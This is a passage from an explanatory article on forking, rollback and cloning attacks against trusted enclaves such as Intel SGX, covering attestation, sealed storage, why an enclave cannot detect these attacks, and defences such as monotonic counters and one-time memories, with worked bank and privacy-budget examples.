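# Fork and rollback attacks on trusted enclaves, and the problem of counting copies

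## Enclaves, attestation and sealed storage

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that runs a program without letting the computer's owner read or alter it. The processor enforces this separation. It also signs statements about which program is running, so that a remote user can check the program before sending it confidential data. Companies use TEEs to manage cryptographic keys, process private data and run AI models on rented machines, according to *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), a paper on protecting the disks of such machines.

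The owner of the machine cannot read the program's saved data or change the program, but can still supply an old copy of the data after a restart (a rollback attack) or start the program twice and divide its users between the two copies (a cloning attack). Researchers call either one a forking attack when it leaves two diverging histories where there should have been one.

The most closely studied TEE is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a set of processor instructions for creating and running protected programs, which Intel calls *enclaves*. In *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas describe the problem SGX addresses as secure remote computation, which means running software on a machine that an untrusted party owns and maintains, with some assurance that the computation is correct and the data stay private. Their example is a cloud service for medical images. Users upload encrypted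 images and send the decryption keys only to an enclave, which holds the code that decrypts, processes and re-encrypts the images. The code that receives and stores the uploads can stay outside the enclave because it handles only encrypted data.

### What the hardware isolates and what the host still controls

SGX reserves a region of memory and blocks every access to it from outside an enclave, including access by the operating system's kernel, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones) and devices that read memory directly. The processor divides the region into 4-kilobyte pages and keeps a table that assigns each page in use to exactly one enclave. As a result, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, nobody can copy the live memory of a running enclave into a second one.

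The host, meaning whoever controls the machine, still controls nearly everything else, including the operating system, disk, network and power. The operating system loads the enclave's code from ordinary memory, so the host knows the enclave's initial contents, and secrets have to be added later. The operating system also controls when the enclave runs and can interrupt it at any point. When an interrupt occurs, the processor saves the enclave's working state in protected memory and puts dummy values in the registers before the operating system takes over.

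The host even manages the protected memory. If space runs short, the operating system can move enclave pages out to ordinary memory and bring them back later. Costan and Devadas describe how the SGX processor protects these pages by encrypting each outgoing page, adding an authentication tag and recording a one-time number for that version in a protected table. When the page comes back, the processor checks it against the number, and an older version fails the check. SGX therefore provides freshness for memory, meaning that data read back is the latest version written. It can do so because the record of the latest version stays under the processor's protection for as long as the power is on.

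Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, describe the host's remaining powers in a form that most later work shares. The host can start, stop and restart an enclave at any time, and can run several instances at once. All messages pass through the host, which can intercept, reorder, drop or replay them. The host also chooses what to return when the enclave requests a file. Chu and colleagues add control of the clock, because the host also supplies the system time.

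Security engineers therefore treat the host as the adversary. The threat could come from a dishonest cloud company or from an intruder with administrator rights, who has the same powers. Brandenburger and colleagues also include software bugs. They leave denial of service out of their model, since a host can stop an enclave by turning off the machine. The customer still has to trust the processor and the enclave's own code. The usual threat model, as Chu and colleagues state it, assumes that the attacker cannot break the memory protection or the cryptography and does not physically tamper with the chip.

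### Measurement: an identity for code

A remote customer can check a program only if it has an identity that the host cannot forge. SGX computes this identity while the operating system loads the enclave. According to Intel's description of the design, *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), the processor logs the contents of the pages, their relative positions and their security flags as they are loaded. The SHA-256 hash of this log is the enclave's measurement, which Intel calls MRENCLAVE. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and changing a single measured byte changes it. Once loading ends, the processor fixes the measurement and accepts no more pages that way.

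The log records positions relative to the start of the enclave, not absolute addresses. Costan and Devadas note that this is deliberate, since it lets the operating system place the enclave wherever there is room without changing its measurement. The hash also contains no serial number, date or machine name, so two customers who load the same file in the same way get the same MRENCLAVE, even on different machines and at different times.

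A second identity, MRSIGNER, is a hash of the public key that verifies the author's signature on the enclave. Enclaves signed with the same key share an MRSIGNER, and the author distinguishes them by a product number and a security version number. MRSIGNER exists mainly for upgrades. A corrected version of a program has a new MRENCLAVE but the same MRSIGNER, which it can use to access its predecessor's data.

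### Attestation and the delivery of secrets

Attestation gives an outside party a signed statement, rooted in the hardware, that an enclave with a given measurement is running on a genuine chip. Anati and colleagues describe a typical case, in which a service provider wants to send a secret to an enclave on someone else's machine.

The provider first sends a challenge containing a nonce, a number used only once. The enclave's code generates a new key pair and writes a short manifest containing the public key and the response to the challenge. It then hashes the manifest and passes the hash to the processor's EREPORT instruction. The processor builds a report from the hash, the enclave's two identities, its version numbers and some settings, and adds an authentication tag for one particular enclave on the same chip to check, Intel's Quoting Enclave. The Quoting Enclave verifies the report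 and replaces the tag with a signature that anyone outside can verify. Intel calls the result a quote.

The untrusted host passes the quote and the manifest back to the provider. The provider checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects, confirms that the manifest matches the hash in the quote and looks for the response to its nonce. If every check passes, it encrypts the secret with the enclave's public key and sends it. The private key exists only in the enclave's memory, so the host cannot decrypt the message it relays.

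The nonce shows that the answer is recent, and the fresh key ties it to a single run of the program. An instance identifier is a random value or key that an enclave creates at start-up to identify that run alone. SGX does not create one automatically, so the enclave's author has to write the code that does. A verifier can rely on that code because the measurement covers it.

How much a quote reveals about the machine depends on the signature scheme. The original design used a group signature, EPID. In its fully anonymous mode, a verifier can tell that a genuine chip signed, but not which one, so a hundred quotes might come from a hundred machines or from one. A pseudonymous mode lets the verifier recognise a platform that has sent it a quote before. Intel's current server processors use conventional elliptic-curve signatures instead, according to Intel's list of SGX processors.

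A genuine quote also does not prove which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which joins attestation to the protocol behind secure web connections. An attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and still divert the client's traffic to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none stopped the diversion.

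### Sealing: storage on a disk the host owns

When an enclave exits, the processor destroys it and its memory is lost. Brandenburger and colleagues call the time from an enclave's start to its stop an epoch. A program that keeps accounts or counts wrong passwords has to carry its state from one epoch to the next, and it can store that state only on the host's disk. Secrets received from outside have to be stored there too, since Anati and colleagues expect many applications to attest once, at enrolment, and rely on stored keys from then on.

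Sealing is the encryption and authentication of enclave data for such storage. The enclave needs a key that it can recover after a power cut and that the host can never obtain, and SGX solves this by computing the key afresh on each request. In slightly simplified form, the instruction EGETKEY returns

$$K_{\text{seal}} = F(\text{chip secrets},\ \text{enclave identity},\ \text{version numbers},\ \text{owner value},\ \text{key ID})$$

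where *F* is a cryptographic function that gives the same output for the same inputs and reveals nothing useful about the secrets. According to Costan and Devadas, the secrets sit in fuses inside the processor, and the chip itself generates one of them, so that even Intel does not hold it. The owner value lets somebody who sells a computer make all sealed data on it unreadable by changing one setting. The key ID is a number that the enclave picks, usually at random, to obtain more than one key. It has to be available again when the data come back, so it normally sits in the open next to the encrypted file.

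The enclave chooses either MRENCLAVE or MRSIGNER as the identity for sealing. Sealing to MRSIGNER allows a new version of a program to read the old version's files, while the security version number prevents old and possibly faulty versions from reading newer data. Sealing to MRENCLAVE is stricter and produces a key that Anati and colleagues describe as available to "any instance of this exact enclave".

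Altered code gets a different sealing key, and so does the same code on a different chip, so a sealed file is useless on another machine. The same code on the same chip always gets the same key, because otherwise a restarted enclave could never open its own files. The inputs to the key are the same whether an enclave has just recovered from a crash or the host has started it beside another that is still running. Briongos and colleagues point out that if a provider attests one enclave and sends it a secret, and the enclave seals that secret to disk, every other instance of the program on that machine can read it too.

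The key also carries no information about time, so a file that the enclave sealed in March still opens in June, even if the enclave has written twenty newer versions since. Costan and Devadas remark that symmetric keys alone cannot provide freshness, and that this is acceptable when the secret never changes, as with an encryption key. It is not acceptable for an account balance. The one-time numbers that protect pages of memory don't help, because they are lost when the power goes off, whereas the host can keep every sealed file it has ever received. Intel's designers were aware of this gap. Anati and colleagues mention that an enclave could add replay protection by using other platform services, such as monotonic counters, which are stored numbers that software can raise but never lower.

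### Confidential virtual machines

SGX is demanding to use because programmers have to separate out the sensitive part of an application and adapt it to run as an enclave. The newer approach protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which Intel says shields a virtual machine's memory and processor state from other software, including the hypervisor that hosts it. Customers can move existing applications into such a confidential virtual machine unmodified, but they have to trust far more code than a small enclave contains. Chu and colleagues report that every major cloud provider offers at least one kind. However, the protection doesn't extend to the disk. The host still controls it, even when it is encrypted, and after a restart the virtual machine cannot distinguish an old disk from the current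 one.

Intel is slowly phasing out SGX. It has dropped SGX from desktop processors but still builds it into server chips, and the Xeon 6+ models of 2026 have both SGX and TDX, according to Intel's product page. In October 2026 it announced that the next Xeon generation, Diamond Rapids, will be the last with SGX (Tom's Hardware, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). Those chips are due in 2027, and Intel plans to support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s.

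### From which program to how many

An instance cap is a rule that at most *k* instances of a program run at the same time. A bank might want *k* = 1 for a program that holds a balance, so that nobody can spend the same money through two copies. A software company might set *k* to the number of licences a customer has bought. If the program were a mind, the cap would limit how many copies of that mind exist at once.

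Attestation can give a lower bound on the number of instances ever started, but enforcing a cap requires an upper bound on the number running now. Suppose that the measured code creates exactly one instance identifier each time it starts, and that a verifier collects the attested identifiers. If the verifier has ten different identifiers, hosts have started the program at least ten times, but there may be an eleventh instance that a host has never connected to this verifier. The verifier also cannot tell whether any of the ten is still running, because a quote is evidence only about the moment of the challenge, and the host may have cut the power a second later.

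*SGX Remote Attestation Is Not Sufficient* (Swami, 2017) gives an early example of the problem, in which a cloud provider starts two copies of one enclave and has both generate keys at the same time. Costan and Devadas found that SGX numbers enclaves with an internal counter that goes up by one at each creation, but EREPORT does not copy that number into the report. Even if it did, the number would distinguish enclaves only on one chip within a single power cycle, and would not show how many still existed. Briongos and colleagues cite Intel's acknowledgement that no mechanism can distinguish two enclaves with the same code on the same platform.

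An upper bound on the number of copies therefore requires a record kept outside the individual enclave, and a program that does no work until the record's keeper admits it. The tools above are enough for the program, since a verifier can read the code, see that it waits for permission and recognise it by its measurement. The record is harder to build. Its keeper needs some way to find out that an instance has stopped, and the host must not be able to rewind or duplicate the record. If the record is stored on a disk, for example, the host can restore an older copy.

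## How rollback and cloning work, and why an enclave cannot notice

The host needs only a backup to restore an old sealed file, and no cryptographic skill. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) proposes that enclaves on several machines protect one another's saved state. It illustrates the damage this can do with a payment program that keeps an account balance inside an enclave. The attacker in the example makes the payments and also controls the machine.

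### A balance of 300 that pays out 400

Suppose the program checks whether the balance covers each payment, deducts the amount, and seals the new balance to disk. The host keeps every sealed file.

| Step | What the host does | Balance in the enclave | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the enclave, which seals its first file | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | Requests a payment of 100 to user 1 | 200 | 100 |
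| 3 | Requests a payment of 200 to user 2 | 0 | 300 |
| 4 | Restarts the enclave and supplies the first file | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | Requests a payment of 100 to user 3 | 200 | 400 |

At step 4 the sealing key decrypts the file and the authentication tag is valid, because the enclave itself produced the file. At step 5 the balance of 300 covers a payment of 100, so the program approves it. Every check passes, but the account has paid out 400 from a balance of 300 and still shows 200. The restart erases the payments from the enclave's record, but users 1 and 2 keep their money. The host can restore the first file again the next day.

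A limit on password guesses fails in the same way. In *Giving State to the Stateless*, Kaptchuk, Green and Miers (2019) name it as a typical application for which such a reset is catastrophic. If an enclave locks after ten wrong guesses at a four-digit PIN, a host that restores the original file after every ninth guess can try all 10,000 PINs in 1,112 runs.

The bank fraud also works without a restart. The host starts two instances, A and B, and gives both the file that records a balance of 300. It sends A the payments to users 1 and 2, which bring A's balance to 0, and sends B the payment to user 3, which leaves B with 200. The payments again total 400.

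Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, describe this kind of attack as a state machine. Let *F* be the program's rule for computing a new state from the current state and an input. An honest host feeds three inputs to one instance:

$$S_1 = F(S_0, I_1), \qquad S_2 = F(S_1, I_2), \qquad S_3 = F(S_2, I_3)$$

With the bank's numbers, $S_0$ is 300 and $S_2$ is 0, so the program refuses the third payment. The dishonest host gives $S_0$ to both instances and sends the third input only to B, which computes

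$$S'_3 = F(S_0, I_3)$$

and approves the payment. B has applied the rule correctly, but it never received the first two inputs. The disk now holds two valid files, one recording 0 and the other 200, and the host can start the next run from either. Matetic and colleagues mention another use of two instances, in which the host sends all updates to one and all read requests to the other. Customers who read the data then never see the updates.

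### A privacy budget spent twice

Some programs ration information instead of money. Under differential privacy, a program adds random noise to its results so that they reveal little about any one person in the data. For any two datasets *X* and *X′* that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs, the program *M* has to satisfy

$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(X') \in S] + \delta$$

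where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and δ is a small allowance for failure. Each further release from the same data reveals a little more, so the data's guardians set a total, called the privacy budget, and the program deducts from it with every answer.

*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) studies such a program for training decision trees on sensitive records inside a TEE. One intended setting is the European Health Data Space, whose rules require that raw health data be processed securely and results be released in anonymised form. In the simple attack the paper describes, the adversary requests a computation. The enclave checks the budget, computes the result, deducts the amount used, seals the new budget and releases the answer. The adversary then requests another computation and supplies the previous sealed file, which still holds the budget from before the deduction.

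An adversary can do harm just by repeating the same request. Each run draws fresh noise, which the adversary can average away. If the noise is independent, averaging a hundred answers reduces its typical size to a tenth. Repetition also weakens the formal guarantee. For a single run at ε = 0.1, leaving δ aside, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. By the simplest accounting rule, the ε values of separate runs add up, so fifty runs raise ε to 5 and the maximum factor to about 148, even though the sealed file still records at most one run.

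The host can sometimes rewind a program without using an old file. An earlier defence, ElephantDP, holds back each answer until the enclave has recorded the spending in storage that the host cannot rewind. Kirschte and colleagues point out that the host can start a computation, time it and stop the enclave before it saves anything. The latest file then still shows the old budget, so the host can repeat the measurement as often as it likes. In a demonstration on datasets of about three records, timing alone revealed an extra record in 29 percent of cases, with false alarms in 0.2 percent. MammothDP therefore records each request before computing the answer. It also fixes the random seed during the first run, so that a rerun after a crash repeats the same noise.

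### Live and non-live cloning

The two-instance attack depends on what the host can copy. Briongos and Soriente distinguish live cloning, which copies a running process and its memory, from non-live cloning, which copies only the code and saved data.

A live clone would have a copy of everything in the original's memory, including the keys of open connections, the instance identifier and any unfinished work, so it could take over a customer's session partway through. SGX's page protection prevents live cloning unless the attacker physically attacks the memory.

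Non-live cloning needs no access to protected memory. The host loads the same program a second time and gives it the same sealed file. SGX allows this on one machine, and Briongos and Soriente note that only the system's resources limit the number of instances. The host cannot spread these clones across a data centre, because the sealed file opens on only one chip. However, a program that fetches its data from a provider after attestation can start on any machine whose quotes the provider accepts.

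A non-live clone lacks the original's connection keys, so a customer has to reconnect when the host moves them from one instance to the other. Having to reconnect is only weak evidence of cloning. Briongos and colleagues describe a customer who mistakes the interruption for a crash, successfully attests the other instance and then reads an outdated value from it.

### Why an attack can look like an honest restart

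Matetic and colleagues give the reason in one line of their slides: the processor keeps no persistent state from one enclave run to the next. The argument can be made exact by listing everything that could influence the program after it starts:

$$V = (P,\ K,\ c,\ r,\ m)$$

What the program does depends only on its code *P*, the keys *K* that the chip derives for that code, the sealed file *c*, the random bits *r* that the program draws, and the sequence *m* of messages that the host delivers, including answers from the operating system.

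In the bank example, user 3's payment request could reach the enclave in three situations. In the first, the enclave seals a balance of 300 and the power fails before anyone has made a payment. An honest host restarts it from that file, which is the latest one, and the request arrives. In the second, the enclave has already paid out the 300, and a dishonest host restarts it from the same old file and relays the same request. In the third, one instance is still making those payments when the host starts another from the old file and relays the request to it.

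The code, keys, file and messages are the same in all three. The random bits differ from run to run, but they come from the same distribution and carry no information about other runs. If *T* is any test that the program might use to raise an alarm, it follows that

$$\Pr[T(V) = \text{alarm} \mid \text{restart}] = \Pr[T(V) = \text{alarm} \mid \text{rollback}] = \Pr[T(V) = \text{alarm} \mid \text{clone}]$$

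A test can therefore detect either attack only if it sometimes raises a false alarm after an honest restart, and a test that always detects them would also stop the program after every power cut. Better programming inside the enclave cannot change this, since *T* stands for any program.

In the third situation, the original instance cannot detect the clone any more than the clone can detect the original. Nothing in the original's memory changes when the host starts another enclave, and everything it can observe is the same as if it were running alone.

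The argument's weak point is its assumption that the messages are the same. User 1 has received 100 and could prove it with a receipt, but the host can block user 1's connection or send user 1 only to an instance whose history includes the payment. However, the host cannot forge a message from an honest outsider. Suppose the program refuses to work until someone who remembers the latest state answers a fresh challenge. The host can stop the program by withholding the answer, but it cannot produce an answer that confirms the old file. The views now differ, and the program can act on the difference. The program therefore needs a record outside the host's control. Customers who remember only their own dealings and never compare them cannot always supply one.

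Timing effects on shared hardware are a narrower exception, which the list above omits. Enclaves on one machine compete for the processor's cache, and Briongos and Soriente have built a detector that uses the resulting delays to find a clone running at the same time. These delays do not help an enclave detect an old file that the host supplies when no clone is running.

### Repairs that fail

While an enclave is running, it can detect an old file by comparing it with a hash of the latest one kept in memory. Brandenburger and colleagues consider this defense and reject it because the enclave's memory disappears when the run ends, so the hash is gone after a restart. Writing the hash to disk does not help, because the host can replace both the hash and the file with old versions.

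A random instance identifier does not let an enclave detect a clone, because each instance can read only its own identifier. Anyone who saw both 7316 from instance A and 2048 from instance B would know that there were two instances, but neither instance has both numbers. A customer can use the identifier to check that a session stays with one instance, but it also changes after every honest restart, so a new number does not prove that the enclave was cloned.

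Suppose each instance wrote its identifier into a sealed lock file to show that the program was already running. The host could give the second instance a disk image from before the lock existed. Even if the host did supply the lock, the second instance could not tell whether the lock's owner was still running or had crashed. A program that refused to start whenever it found a lock would never restart after a power cut.

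Fresh randomness can add to the damage, as the privacy budget shows. Kaptchuk and colleagues warn that a run may fork even when the host has to repeat the same input, because the program draws different random bits the second time. Some identification protocols become insecure under such reruns. Kaptchuk and colleagues propose computing the random bits from the inputs with a secret key, so that a replay gives the same output as before. This makes a replay harmless only if something else prevents the host from changing the input.

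A timestamp in the sealed file helps detect a rollback only if the enclave has a clock that the host cannot set. Intel's support note *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, reviewed in 2021, states that an SGX enclave on a Linux server had no way to obtain a trusted time. If the enclave takes the time from the operating system, the host can set the clock back to match the file.

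Even a perfect clock would not solve the main problem, because a timestamp records when the enclave wrote a file, not whether it has written another since. On Friday, a file from Monday may be out of date, or it may still be the latest because nobody has made a payment since.

Kaptchuk and colleagues describe a similar failure with a public ledger, a shared record that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. The enclave posts its encrypted state to the ledger and, before each later step, requires a copy of the ledger with proof that it is genuine. The host delivers that copy and can substitute one from last week. The old copy is also genuine, and the enclave has no trusted source of time to check its age. Posting the state to the ledger therefore does not by itself prevent rollback if the host controls which version the enclave receives.

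The last fix is to ask the operating system how many instances of the program are running. The host controls the operating system and can make it report one instance, whatever the true number. Instances could try to find each other by sending messages, but those also pass through the host, so an instance that gets no reply cannot tell whether it is alone or the host dropped its message. SGX gives an enclave no way to get the count from the processor either. If a future processor supplied one, it would cover only one chip at one moment, so it could detect A and B running side by side on that chip but not a restart from an old file.

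### Running one instance at a time

Even if Intel built a processor that refused to start a program while another instance of it was running, the host could still keep two histories going. It could start the enclave from the file of history A, serve one group of customers, stop the enclave and store the new file. It could then do the same with history B for a second group, and later return to A. Brandenburger and colleagues describe this as multiplexing copies, and point out that a fork made with a single instance always involves at least one rollback. Customers in each group would notice only that the service is sometimes slow or briefly unavailable.

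Briongos and Soriente point out that if the enclave can already reject old files, running two instances one after the other does not create a fork. In their example, the second instance starts only after the first has sealed $S_2$, so it has to load $S_2$, and the third input produces the ordinary $S_3$. To fork such a program, the host has to run the instances at the same time, so that both load the latest state before either has updated it.

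Preventing forks thus requires both fresh state and a limit on simultaneous instances, and neither guarantees the other. Even under an instance cap of *k* = 1, a host can alternate between separate histories without ever running two instances at once. The number of histories is limited only by disk space and by how long each can stay paused.

### Copying and one-time programs

Before enclaves existed, Tygar and Yee observed that any electronic representation of currency can be duplicated, because computers can always copy stored data, whatever it means to the software. A sealed balance can be copied too, and encryption controls who can read it but does not limit how often someone can use it.

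*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) studies the same limit in a more abstract setting. It defines a one-time program for a function *f* as one that lets its holder compute *f*(*x*) for a single input *x* of the holder's choice. The holder must learn nothing more about *f* than that result reveals. A *k*-time program allows *k* evaluations. Software alone cannot achieve this for any *k*, because the holder can copy the program before using it and run the copy on another input.

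Their solution adds a very simple device, the one-time memory. It stores two keys, $k_0$ and $k_1$, and a tamper-proof bit that starts at 0. When the user enters a choice *b*, the device checks that the bit is 0, sets it to 1 and outputs $k_b$. It answers every later request with an error, so the user can never get the other key.

In outline, a compiler turns the original program into an encrypted circuit that needs one key for each bit of the input. For each bit, a separate one-time memory holds two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. Reading one key from each memory lets the user run the circuit on one input and no other. The user can copy the software freely, but the copies are useless without unused memories.

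The tamper-proof bit survives a power cut, and nobody can set it back to 0. An SGX enclave cannot get both properties from its own memory and a sealed file. Goldwasser and colleagues also considered a design much closer to an enclave, a protected general-purpose processor with a counter to limit the number of executions. They preferred the one-time memory because a full processor is complex and uses its secret key at every step, which gives an attacker many chances to observe a leak. Suitable devices have not reached the market. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post about later research, suggests that this is why nobody uses one-time programs, and describes an attempt to build them from hardware already present in phones and cloud services.

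Quantum copy-protection would instead store a program, or a key that it needs, in a quantum state, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Quantum states alone cannot produce one-time programs, but *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (Broadbent, Gharibian and Zhou, 2015) combines them with a hardware token that keeps no memory. The state encodes two secrets, and the measurement needed to obtain one spoils the state for obtaining the other. The scheme works only if the token rejects quantum queries. *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware, Random Access Codes* (2025) notes that the scheme's security proof covers only a linear number of queries, fewer than the original paper claimed.

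## Monotonic counters: tying saved state to a number that only rises

The one-time memory of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum depends on one bit that survives a power cut and never returns to 0. A monotonic counter extends this idea from a bit to a number that can only rise. Many PCs have a few of these counters in their Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip.

A monotonic counter gives an enclave one piece of information about earlier runs that the host cannot roll back. The saved state itself can stay on the host's disk, however large it is.

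### The basic algorithm

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CHIMERA*, a paper on how groups of enclaves recover from crashes, describe counters as the most popular and general defence against rollback. In the plain version, an enclave makes each update in three steps:

1. Raise the counter and note its new value, *c*.
2. Seal the new state together with *c*, and have the host write the file to disk.
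3. Release the result to the customer.

After a restart, the enclave checks the file before doing anything else:

4. Open the sealed file that the host supplies, and read the number *s* inside it.
5. Read the counter's current value, *c*.
6. Continue if *s* = *c*, and stop if the two differ.

Suppose the bank's counter is at 41 and the file on disk records a balance of 300 and the number 41. A payment of 100 raises the counter to 42 and produces a file with a balance of 200 and the number 42. A payment of 200 then raises the counter to 43 and produces a file with a balance of 0 and the number 43. If the power fails, an honest host supplies the latest file, and the enclave resumes with a balance of 0 because the file's number matches the counter. If a dishonest host supplies the file with the balance of 300, the enclave stops because the file's number is 41 and the counter is at 43. The host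 cannot change the 41 to 43, because the enclave sealed the number together with the balance.

The host relays the counter's responses, so it could record the response "41" and replay it later. To prevent this, the enclave sends a nonce with its request, and the device that holds the counter authenticates the nonce together with the value.

The counter can show that a file is old, but it cannot recover the latest one. If the host has deleted file 43, the balance is lost. The check also doesn't stop the host from starting two enclaves from file 43, since both will find that the file's number matches the counter.

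SGX leaves such protection to each program's developers. *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs*, by Jangid, Chen and colleagues, describes it as hard to implement and validate. Much of the difficulty comes from steps 1 and 2.

### A crash between the counter and the disk

The counter and the disk are separate devices, and no single operation changes both, so the power can fail after one has changed but before the other has. Liu and colleagues call this the "inc-store consistency dilemma" because an interruption between the two steps causes a different problem depending on which step comes first.

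In the order above, the enclave raises the counter before it saves the new file. Suppose the counter goes from 41 to 42 for the payment of 100, and the power fails before the new file reaches the disk. The only file left has the number 41, so the enclave rejects it. Trying again does not help, because the counter will never return to 41 and no file with the number 42 exists. The enclave cannot recover its state, even though the host is honest and nobody has received any money.

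The table of possible crash points shows why the enclave cannot make an exception for accidents. In every row, the counter starts at 41, the balance starts at 300, and the customer requests a payment of 100.

| What happened | Counter at restart | File the host supplies | Result of the check | What the enclave ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power fails before the counter rises | 41 | 300, numbered 41 | Match | Continue from 300 |
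| Power fails after the counter rises, before the file is on disk | 42 | 300, numbered 41 | File is one behind | Continue from 300 |
| Power fails after the file is on disk | 42 | 200, numbered 42 | Match | Continue from 200 |
| The payment goes through, then the host restarts the enclave from the old file | 42 | 300, numbered 41 | File is one behind | Refuse |

The accident in the second row and the attack in the fourth leave the enclave with the same counter value and the same file, but they require opposite responses. Liu and colleagues conclude that a node recovering from such a mismatch cannot distinguish "a benign crash" from a deliberate rollback.

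If a program accepted files that were one behind the counter, a dishonest host would exploit this repeatedly. It could request a payment, restore the previous file and request another, so that every second payment would be missing from the balance. With payments of 100, the account that started at 300 would pay out 600.

The other order is to save first. The enclave seals the new state with the next number, 42, waits until the file is on disk, and only then raises the counter and releases the result. If it crashes between the two steps, it can still restart from the old file, because the counter is still at 41. The customer then sends the request again. However, the host can now interrupt the enclave on purpose and collect several files with the same number.

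| Step | What the host does | Counter | Files it now holds | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the enclave from its current file | 41 | 300 (41) | 0 |
| 2 | Requests 100 for user 1 and cuts the power once the new file is on disk | 41 | 300 (41), 200 (42) | 0 |
| 3 | Restarts from the file with 300 and requests 300 for user 2 | 42 | 300 (41), 200 (42), 0 (42) | 300 |
| 4 | Restarts from the file with 200, which matches the counter | 42 | The same three | 300 |
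| 5 | Requests 200 for user 3 | 43 | The same three and 0 (43) | 500 |

Although the counter never goes down, it fails to protect the balance because two different states have the number 42, and the enclave cannot determine which of them led to a payment. Saving the state before raising the counter therefore keeps the account usable but lets the host overspend it. Raising the counter first protects the bank's money but can lock the account permanently.

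### When the state is itself a number

The dilemma does not arise if the program only needs to save the count. Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM*, used this in an early scheme to limit how often someone may use a piece of data.

One example is an electronic wallet that works offline. The issuer of the money signs a balance and stores it on the user's device. A merchant can check the signature but, without a connection to the issuer, cannot tell whether the user has already spent that balance in another shop. If the device has a counter, the merchant's terminal raises it at each purchase and signs the new balance together with the counter's new value. An old balance then no longer matches the counter. This is the basic algorithm again, with the same weakness. If the device fails after the counter rises but before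 the terminal signs, the user has no valid balance left.

Their other wallet replaces the signed balance with a signing key that works at most *n* times. The issuer encrypts the key so that only the user's TPM can decrypt it. Each signature is worth a fixed sum. To pay, the user has the TPM sign a random number chosen by the merchant, who later exchanges the signature for money. The TPM raises a counter each time the key is used, so the remaining balance is *n* minus the number of uses, and there is no balance file for the user to replace with an older one. If the TPM raises the counter before it signs, a crash can waste a signature but can't give the user an extra one.

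Sarmenta and colleagues call such a key a count-limited object, meaning an encrypted key or piece of data that the TPM will use only while a particular counter is within a set range. Copying the encrypted file gains the user nothing, since every copy depends on the same counter in the same chip. Several objects can also share a counter, so a music shop could put a hundred encrypted songs on a customer's device and let the customer open any ten.

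The proposal also includes objects that can move from one TPM to another. A counter limits the transfers so that at most *n* copies are usable at any time, however often people pass them on. A user could lend a film like a book, and people could pass on a digital coin with *n* = 1 without contacting its issuer. This use comes closest to an instance cap, but it does not limit how many programs each machine starts with the data once the TPM has decrypted it. It limits only how many TPMs can use an object, and it assumes that every TPM involved is sound.

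The TPMs of the time could not run this scheme. Each object needs its own counter, but the TPM specification required only four, and only one of them was usable between reboots. Sarmenta and colleagues proposed keeping many virtual counters on the ordinary disk, arranged as a hash tree, in which every node contains a hash of the nodes below it. Changing any counter changes the hash at the top, so the TPM can protect all the counters by protecting that one value. Reading or raising one of *N* counters takes a number of steps proportional to log *N*, and a binary tree for a million counters has about twenty levels. The TPM would need new commands to do this. *Offline Count-Limited Certificates*, a follow-up by Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, uses only widely available hardware functions but gives a weaker guarantee, that someone will detect any overuse.

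CHIMERA applies a similar idea to enclaves that vote. Its machines keep identical transaction logs and elect a leader for each numbered period, or epoch, with one vote per machine. If a host could roll its enclave back to before a vote, the enclave might vote again for a different candidate, and two leaders could be elected. The enclave therefore has to preserve its current epoch and its vote.

Liu and colleagues tie the epoch to the counter, so that both rise by one at every update. Suppose an enclave restarts with a file from epoch 41 and finds the counter at 42. It cannot tell whether it crashed before saving or the host supplied an old file, so it sets its epoch to 42 and does not vote in that epoch. It loses one vote if it crashed before saving, but it does not vote again if it had already voted. The transaction log is much too large to fit in a counter, so the enclave recovers it from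 the other machines.

This works because the counter value is enough to reconstruct the epoch, and because abstaining is safe whatever happened before. A bank cannot work out an account balance from a counter value, and it has no safe default that would still let customers use their money.

### Recording which update took place

For other programs, the protected device has to count updates and also record something about the content of each one. *Attested Append-Only Memory*, by Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, describes an early design of this kind, a small trusted log called A2M. The machine that holds the log can add entries but cannot overwrite them, and the device signs statements about what each numbered entry contains.

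Chun and colleagues designed A2M for services replicated on several machines, some of which may send false messages. Without trusted components, such a service fails once a third of its machines are faulty. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) traces this limit to equivocation, or making conflicting statements to different parties. With A2M, a service can tolerate *f* faulty machines out of 2*f* + 1, instead of needing 3*f* + 1. A forked enclave also equivocates, since it reports the balance as 0 to one customer and 200 to another.

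A trusted log needs a good deal of protected storage. Levin and colleagues reduced the trusted part to little more than a counter and a key, in a device that they call a trinket. The user asks the trinket to move counter *i* from its current value *c* to a new value *c′* and to tie this step to a message with the hash *h*. The trinket checks that *c′* is not below *c*, sets the counter to *c′* and returns

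$$a = \text{Sign}_K(I,\ i,\ c,\ c',\ h)$$

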